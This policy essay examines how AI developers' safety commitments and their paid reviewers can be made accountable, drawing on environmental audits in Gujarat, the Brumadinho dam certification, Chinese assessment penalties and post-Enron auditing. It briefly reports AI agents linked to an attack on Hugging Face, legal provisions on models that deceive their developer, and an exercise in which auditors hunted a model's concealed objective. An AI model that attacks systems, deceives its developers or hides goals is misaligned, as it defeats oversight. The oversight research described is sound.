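Environmental regulators have more experience checking whether companies keep their promises after an approval. Canadian law let companies destroy fish habitat if they created new habitat to replace it. Quigley and Harper (2006), scientists at Canada's fisheries department, visited and measured 52 of these projects. In about 86%, the company had destroyed more habitat than the permit allowed, created less than it required, or both. Two-thirds of the projects caused a net loss of habitat area.

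These conditions were binding, and inspectors could check them by simple measurement. The result is discouraging for AI, where many promises are neither binding nor as easy to check. The study covers 52 projects in one programme, which may not be typical, so it does not show how often companies break promises in general. In some cases the company may also have found that the site was different from what was expected.

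In a companion study, Quigley and Harper examined how productive the new habitat was in 16 projects. About 63% of the projects resulted in a net loss of productivity, and they calculated that creating twice as much habitat as a company destroyed would not always have been enough to prevent one. A company could therefore have done exactly what it promised and still failed to protect the fish.

In 2011, British Columbia's Auditor General found that the province's Environmental Assessment Office had approved projects with commitments that were not clearly measurable or enforceable, and that it did too little monitoring to know whether the measures worked. An inspector can't easily tell whether a company has kept a promise to protect wildlife "where appropriate". Regulators should make commitments checkable before they approve a project, while the company still wants something from them.

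### Checks after approval

Setting a deadline is the simplest way to make a promise checkable. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of tests three days later than its policy required. The delay hardly mattered, but nobody could dispute that it had happened. The companies that signed the White House Accord have similarly committed to having auditors and controls in place by certain dates. Meeting a deadline does not show that the work was good, though, and a company in a hurry may run a superficial test to meet it.

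Naming an officer responsible for a safety plan gives investigators someone to question. Stelling and colleagues scored most companies zero on whether they had a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. British financial regulators require banks to assign responsibilities to named senior managers. After the bank TSB botched a move to new computer systems in 2018 and locked many customers out of their accounts, the regulators fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that a key supplier was ready. An AI company could similarly make a named manager responsible for confirming that a testing environment is isolated. However, the company might pick someone who has the title but no power to stop the test.

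Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026 and named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Personal liability might make executives more careful, or it might lead them to avoid receiving written reports of problems.

Incident reports can show that a safety case is no longer true. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours. But under SB 53 a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone, so the attack on Hugging Face might have qualified only under a separate provision about models that deceive their developer. These deadlines also depend on the developer noticing the incident, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only a week after it ended. A safety case that relies on monitoring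 should therefore be open to challenge whenever an outsider discovers an incident first.

Employees may notice early when a developer breaks its safety plan. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law does not list outside evaluators or journalists among the protected recipients. Two of the safety employees OpenAI dismissed believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with evaluators. Even if they are right, this part of the law may not cover them. Legislators could extend the protection to reports made to evaluators who are bound to keep trade secrets confidential.

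An expiry date requires the developer to renew its safety case or withdraw the system. Without one, the case stays in force until someone proves that it no longer holds. The five years that Australian offshore operators get would be far too long for AI. A developer could set a limit of six months and end the case sooner if it gave the model new tools or learned that an important safeguard had failed. Someone outside the company has to enforce the limit, because the company could otherwise extend its own deadline.

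### Do penalties make plans vaguer?

If a company can be fined for breaking a precise promise but not for making a vague one, its lawyers will prefer vague promises. American courts encourage this by treating general boasts about quality or safety as "puffery" that no reasonable person would rely on. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but regard that exposure as part of a framework's purpose.

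Companies' behaviour since the laws were passed partly supports the objection. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues consider less comprehensive than its voluntary policy. This looks like the advice of a cautious lawyer, who would keep the document that the state can enforce short and put the more ambitious promises elsewhere. But OpenAI's 2026 legal framework goes further than its voluntary one in some respects, so the law also seems to have added commitments.

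Much of the vagueness came before the laws. Most companies were already using phrases like "may consider" in 2025, and xAI removed its thresholds a month before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause soon after the law took effect, but it cited competition as the reason. SaferAI could test the objection better by scoring the 2026 frameworks against the same 65 criteria and comparing companies covered by the laws with companies that are not. If precision fell mainly among the covered companies, the objection would be much stronger.

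SB 53's fines are too small to stop a company from breaking its plan, so they are probably also too small to have much effect on how the plan is worded. Higher fines would deter more violations but also give companies more reason to write vague plans, so legislators who raise them should also limit how vague a plan can be. They could require numerical thresholds, named officers and dates, and let the company propose the values. They could also adopt a rule from contract law, under which courts often read an ambiguous term against whoever wrote it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to meet the stricter reading of its promise about GPT-5.3-Codex or rewrite the promise before the release.

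## How can paid consultants and reviewers be held accountable?

A developer can hire a consultant to write some or all of a safety case, and a reviewer to examine it. The developer usually wants a favourable answer from both, and can hire somebody else next time if it doesn't get one. Even a client that needs the truth may not be told it. The Ministry of Defence paid BAE Systems and QinetiQ to work on the Nimrod's safety case, and neither told the ministry how much of it was unfinished.

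Governments have tried to solve this problem in other industries by changing who pays the reviewer, repeating some of the reviewer's work, or threatening reviewers with bans and prison. The best evidence on any of these remedies comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to get an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires a private auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution in its air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. The court foresaw that auditors might favour their clients, so it limited them to three consecutive years at the same plant, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

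These precautions did not work. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (nearly $500) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, left about half under the old system, and changed four things for the others:

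1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

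Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated some readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The results for dust and soot from factory boilers show how much the auditors had been inventing:

| Share of readings | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Old system, just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
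| New system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. An auditor who makes up a number has good reason to choose one in this range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut such false reports by about 80% but did not end them, as the last row of the table shows.

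Average pollution from plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. This makes sense, because the regulator rarely closed plants that were slightly over the limit, but often threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity if they polluted at more than ten times the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

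The pollution result is less certain than the honesty result. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to about 0.11 standard deviations. But Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the plants' earlier violations.

### Which parts of the reform mattered?

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the pool or the repeat visits. Reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. The timing suggests that the bonus had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise this change, so something else could have caused the jump.

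The evidence on repeat visits is weaker. Audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old system when someone had recently repeated one of their readings, perhaps because they realised that somebody might check those plants too.

Some firms in the experiment audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore wasn't due only to better auditors joining the scheme. Extra income alone doesn't explain it either, since a firm could have spent that money on doing better work everywhere.

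This is also evidence that people who work closely with a client can be impartial. The auditors could measure pollution accurately, and did so much more often when they no longer profited from lying.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. If plants had still chosen their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would have kept winning clients despite the repeat visits. If the pool had paid auditors more but nobody had checked their reports, they could have kept the money and gone on inventing numbers.

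Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The experiment did not settle who should fund such a system permanently, because the researchers raised the pool's money themselves. It also lasted only two years, and in a longer scheme the people making the repeat visits might start colluding with the auditors.

### The Brumadinho dam

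On 25 January 2019 a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho, in south-eastern Brazil. The mine's offices and canteen stood directly below the dam. The collapse killed 272 people, including two unborn children.

Four months before the Brumadinho dam collapsed, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection and certification company, declared it stable. The mine's owner, Vale, needed this declaration because Brazilian mining companies must submit one for each dam twice a year, and must stop operating the dam if they can't, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026).

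Several other firms had already refused to certify the dam, according to *Dammbruch von Brumadinho* (2026), a factsheet from ECCHR, a human rights group that supports a criminal complaint over the disaster. Internal emails suggest that TÜV SÜD's Brazilian staff feared losing Vale's business if they refused too. Brazilian investigators say the staff then lowered their standard so that the dam would reach the required safety factor, the ratio of its strength to the forces acting on it.

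TÜV SÜD denies liability. It says the dam was stable when its engineers signed, that the declarations met Brazilian rules, and that an official inspection two months before the collapse raised no safety concerns. It also says the German parent company took no part in issuing the declarations.

If the allegations are true, Vale could get its declaration because it was free to keep asking. Imagine that each auditor has only a 10% chance of approving an unsafe dam. A company that can approach seven auditors, one after another, has about an even chance of finding one who will:

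1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

Random assignment would bring this back down to 10%. A rule making one auditor's refusal final would do the same, but a company with a safe dam would be stuck if its auditor made a mistake. A less drastic rule would require the company to tell the regulator about every auditor it approached and what each concluded. AI developers could make the same disclosure for their safety cases.

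Nearly eight years after the collapse, no court has decided whether TÜV SÜD or its staff are responsible:

| Proceedings | Who is involved | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil case in Munich | 1,456 relatives and survivors, and two municipalities, claim over €600 million from TÜV SÜD | Engineers are giving evidence; the court should rule in 2027 |
| Criminal case in Brazil | 16 people, including TÜV SÜD employees and Vale's former chief executive | Hearings run until May 2027; the judge may then send the case to a jury |
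| Criminal investigation in Munich | One German TÜV SÜD manager | No charge; the time limit expires in January 2029 |

The Munich civil court is applying Brazilian law and heard an expert on it for three days in May. The German company's role is a central question. According to dpa-AFX's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien* (2026), one Brazilian engineer testified on 2 December that the German engineer was seen as a kind of superior. The claimants' lawyer says the Brazilian staff showed the German engineer a presentation about their doubts, and that the decision to certify came straight afterwards.

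Proving causation is another difficulty. The claimants argue that if TÜV SÜD had refused to certify the dam, warnings and evacuations would have followed. TÜV SÜD replies that nobody has conclusively established a causal link between its certification and the collapse. An AI reviewer could similarly argue that the developer, which decides whether to release the model, might have released it without the reviewer's approval.

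A €600 million claim should frighten any certifier, but a penalty that comes eight years later does little to improve the certifier's next decision. AI can change a great deal in that time. ChatGPT, for example, came out almost four years after the dam collapsed. A Brazilian court has barred TÜV SÜD from issuing new reports in the country. This kind of sanction is more useful in a fast-moving industry because it can take effect while the lawsuits continue.

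### China's penalties for environmental consultants

China relies more heavily on punishment. In December 2018 it stopped requiring the consultants who write environmental impact assessments to hold a special licence, and at the same time raised the penalties for bad work. If an assessment has serious faults, such as false data or major omissions, these penalties apply:

| Who is punished | Penalty |
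|---|---|
| The consulting firm | A fine of three to five times its fee, loss of the fee, and a possible ban |
| The people who led or did most of the work | A five-year ban from writing assessments, or a lifetime ban after a criminal conviction |
| The company that commissioned it | A fine of 500,000 to 2 million yuan, with separate fines for its managers |

Since March 2021, China's criminal law has also named environmental assessors among the professionals who can go to prison for deliberately providing false documents. The maximum sentence is usually five years, but it rises to ten if the document concerns a major project affecting public safety and causes especially heavy losses.

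Fining the client as well as the consultant is a good idea, because it gives the client a reason not to look for the most obliging firm. The personal bans matter too, since a consultant can otherwise close a disgraced firm and open another.

The fines on firms are weaker than they look. A consultant who would lose the job by being honest gains the whole fee by giving in. If officials catch the consultant, the firm loses that fee and pays up to five times as much again. The fine alone deters the firm only if the chance of being caught is above one in six:

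1 / (1 + 5) ≈ 17%

It is one in four at the minimum fine of three times the fee. The threat of a ban lowers both figures, but only for people who expect to stay in the business.

Public consultation can expose careless copying in a consultant's report, but it might miss invented data that looks plausible. In March 2020 the authorities published a draft assessment for dredging a shipping channel in Shenzhen Bay, and members of the public noticed that it mentioned Zhanjiang, another port city, 35 times. The institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that wrote the assessment had evidently copied from another report, and its own checks should have caught the error. Officials stopped the consultation and fined both the institute and the body that had commissioned the work.

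There doesn't appear to be good evidence on whether the tougher penalties have improved Chinese assessments overall. Simply comparing reports from before and after 2018 would not isolate the effect of the penalties, because abolishing the licence also let many new firms into the market. The number of punishments isn't a reliable measure either, since it could rise because consultants got worse or because officials looked harder.

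### Financial auditing after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work, including consulting. An auditor that upsets such a client risks losing the consulting income as well as the audit fees.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Auditors of public companies can no longer do certain other work for the same client, such as keeping its books or designing its financial systems. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose accounts are being audited, hires the auditor. The partner in charge must change every five years, but the audit firm can stay indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had argued for making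 companies change audit firms as well, but Congress did not adopt this.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory levy, so the inspectors don't depend on the firms they inspect for money. Auditors still get their fees from the companies they audit.

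Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) tested whether inspection helps by comparing auditors in foreign countries that let the Board's inspectors in with auditors in countries that refused. Auditors whom the Board could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups of countries may have differed in other ways, but the result fits what happened in Gujarat.

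The evidence for limiting consulting is less clear. In American audits, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that auditors who earned more from other services were less willing to issue such warnings. Auditors may have feared for their reputations, or the harm may have been too rare for the study to detect. There is still a case for the limits, because an auditor who designed a system has an obvious reason not to criticise it.

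Two decades of inspections have not made auditing reliable. The Board's inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in about 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and about 39% in 2024. Inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so these figures are not averages for all companies. The accounts in these cases may also have been correct. Still, the figures suggest that many auditors sign without doing enough work, even when they know their work may be inspected.

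Checks also lose their value if the auditor knows about them in advance. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, paid $50 million in 2019 after some of its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the Board was about to inspect and used them to improve the files for those audits. The colleges in Gujarat avoided this by arriving unannounced.

### Who pays the people who review AI?

METR has relied on donations and has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Apollo Research has earned part of its income from work for developers. Donations are less likely than developers' payments to influence a particular review, but a reviewer funded by donations can still have conflicts of interest. For example, Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety research, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

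Evaluators' dependence on developers for access may be a bigger problem than their dependence on them for money. An evaluator that loses access to a developer's models cannot evaluate them, whoever pays its salaries. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers affected its report on four of them. Paying evaluators from a central pool would not change this if each developer could still decide who gets access. Assigning evaluators to developers therefore matters more in AI than assigning auditors to factories did in Gujarat, where an auditor turned away by one factory could visit another.

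Large consulting firms have a more familiar conflict of interest. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. Nine months later Anthropic chose Accenture as a partner in embedded evaluation. An unfavourable report on Claude's safety could hurt Accenture's own sales, much as an unfavourable audit of Enron would have hurt Andersen's consulting business. Accenture may still do the work honestly, and its experience of checking large organisations could be valuable.

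### California's laws on AI auditors

California's governor signed the first American laws regulating AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes how the laws work together.

From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells certain AI audits in California to register with the state. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or take a job if a financial or other interest would be likely to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help a court or regulator if an audited model later caused harm.

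SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, in which the state recognises some organisations as Independent Verification Organizations. Nine days after signing the laws, the governor ordered officials to move some deadlines forward by about a year. He also raised the possibility of placing these organisations inside frontier AI companies.

Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. A California law signed the next day does require independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, so legislators evidently don't object to compulsory audits in principle. KultureGeek's *Californie* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the two auditor laws. A company can more easily support rules for auditors when it can still choose whether to use one.

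The registration rule covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. It would probably cover a check on whether a developer follows its own framework, because SB 53 requires developers to do so, but it might not cover a review of whether a safety case is convincing.

The client can still choose and pay the auditor. Milad Pira, a professor at California State University, Bakersfield, defends this in KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors*: "Independence is not about who writes the check." He thinks the important question is whether the auditor can tell the truth without consequences. The Gujarat experiment partly supports him, since the old system failed mainly because honest auditors lost business. But the plants there also stopped paying the auditors, so the experiment doesn't show that auditors can stay honest when the client pays them.

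According to Mondaq, an audit can also help a developer reduce its legal liability for harm. This could encourage developers to commission audits, but it gives them a new reason to look for a lenient auditor. If a favourable report protects the developer in court, the auditor should face some liability if that report was careless. Otherwise, the people harmed might be unable to recover enough compensation from either the developer or the auditor.

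### Calls for accreditation

Some people want a body to certify that AI reviewers are competent and independent. One is Avani Desai, whose company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the White House Accord requires outside auditors or evaluators without defining who qualifies. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work.

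Her company would probably benefit from such rules, because it is already accredited and a new competitor would have to earn accreditation. That is a reason to examine the qualifications closely, but much less of a reason to reject her other proposals. Disclosing conflicts would also have disadvantages for Schellman.

Josephine Schwab, an AI governance researcher, makes a similar argument about New York in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. She would let developers choose their own assessors for about 18 months while the state set up accreditation. She also wants to stop developers from using confidentiality agreements to hide an assessor's findings from the regulator. That rule could help even before anyone agrees on what qualifications assessors need.

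Accreditation did not stop the false reports in Gujarat. Every auditor there had a certificate from the regulator, and each audit team had to meet technical standards and renew its certificate every two years.

### What each remedy would cost

A single review by six people over four months would cost about $600,000, on the rough estimate used earlier for compliance reviews. If twelve developers each had two such reviews a year, the pool would need

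12 × 2 × $600,000 = $14.4 million

If the developers' combined revenue were $50 billion, a levy of about 0.03% would cover the cost of the reviews. Repeating a fifth of them would add nearly $3 million. Money is therefore a much smaller obstacle than the shortage of people who can do the work.

| Remedy | What it would prevent | What it would leave | Main cost in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from a pool | A developer rewarding a favourable report with more fees | Developers could still grant access only to friendly reviewers | A levy of perhaps $14 million a year |
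| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping for a lenient reviewer | The reviewer could still be careless | Staff to match reviewers to models; some poor matches |
| Rotation | Reviewers getting too close to one company | The next reviewer may be just as keen to please | Weeks of relearning at each change |
| Repeat checks | Invented results and skipped work | Honest disagreements about the argument | About a fifth more review work if a fifth is repeated |
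| Professional licensing | Unqualified reviewers, and the return of those struck off | Qualified reviewers who want to keep a client | Fees, examinations and fewer new entrants |
| Legal liability | Some dishonest or very careless work | Harm that nobody can trace to the review | Insurance, lawsuits and reviewers who leave the field |

Assignment and repeat checks look like the best place to start, because they deal with the two most worrying possibilities: that a developer will pick the reviewer most likely to approve, and that the reviewer won't do the work. A developer could keep a limited right to object, for instance to a reviewer who also works for a competitor, if it gave the regulator its reasons. A fee pool should follow, because a regulator can't easily assign a reviewer if the developer controls the fee. Rotation is less attractive because the new team would have to learn how the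 company trains and monitors its models, and a short review might end before it had.

Repeat checks are also harder in AI than in Gujarat, where a college could take a second sample of waste water and compare the two readings. A second AI team can rerun a jailbreak test, but it may disagree with the first about whether the overall argument is sound, without either team being wrong. A regulator could still test reviewers by planting a hidden fault in a model and asking them to find it. Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded, and the fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. The regulator would therefore have to give every reviewer proper access before blaming anyone for failing.

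### Are there enough reviewers, and could a court judge them?

Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, but the Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure AI assessments. With so few available, random assignment might send a biosecurity specialist to examine a company's network security. A regulator could avoid this by choosing at random only among those with the right skills. Even a random choice between two assessors would prevent the developer from always getting the one it preferred.

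Money and access partly explain the shortage. When the pool in Gujarat offered nearly twice the usual price, more auditors volunteered than the scheme could use. Higher fees would attract AI reviewers more slowly, because AI expertise takes longer to acquire and developers can pay researchers far more than a non-profit can. Governments could add capacity by lending staff from their own AI institutes for the repeat checks. Like the engineering colleges, the institutes would not compete with the reviewers for business.

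Heavy legal liability could make the shortage worse. A non-profit with a few dozen employees could not pay a claim like the one against TÜV SÜD, and an insurer would struggle to price the risk. Auditing lost a large firm this way when Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its prosecution over Enron. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

The lack of an agreed standard is a better argument against broad liability. A professional is usually negligent if they took less care than a competent colleague would have, but reviewers of AI safety cases have barely begun to agree on what a competent review involves. If METR judged a risk to be very low and turned out to be wrong, a court would have little to compare METR's reasoning with. Fear of being sued could also push reviewers towards conclusions too vague to use.

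A court can judge many failures by establishing what someone read, what they believed and whether they reported it, even if experts can't agree on how to measure the danger. For example, QinetiQ's employee signed off the Nimrod work without reading the reports, and engineers are accused of certifying the Brumadinho dam despite doubting its safety.

For now, the law could hold AI reviewers liable for dishonesty and for gross carelessness, such as claiming to have run tests that they skipped, but not for an honest judgement they explained that later proved wrong. Reviewers would need to keep their notes and record any serious disagreement within the team. Legislators could extend the liability once the profession has standards. Publishing the results of repeat checks would help the profession develop those standards.
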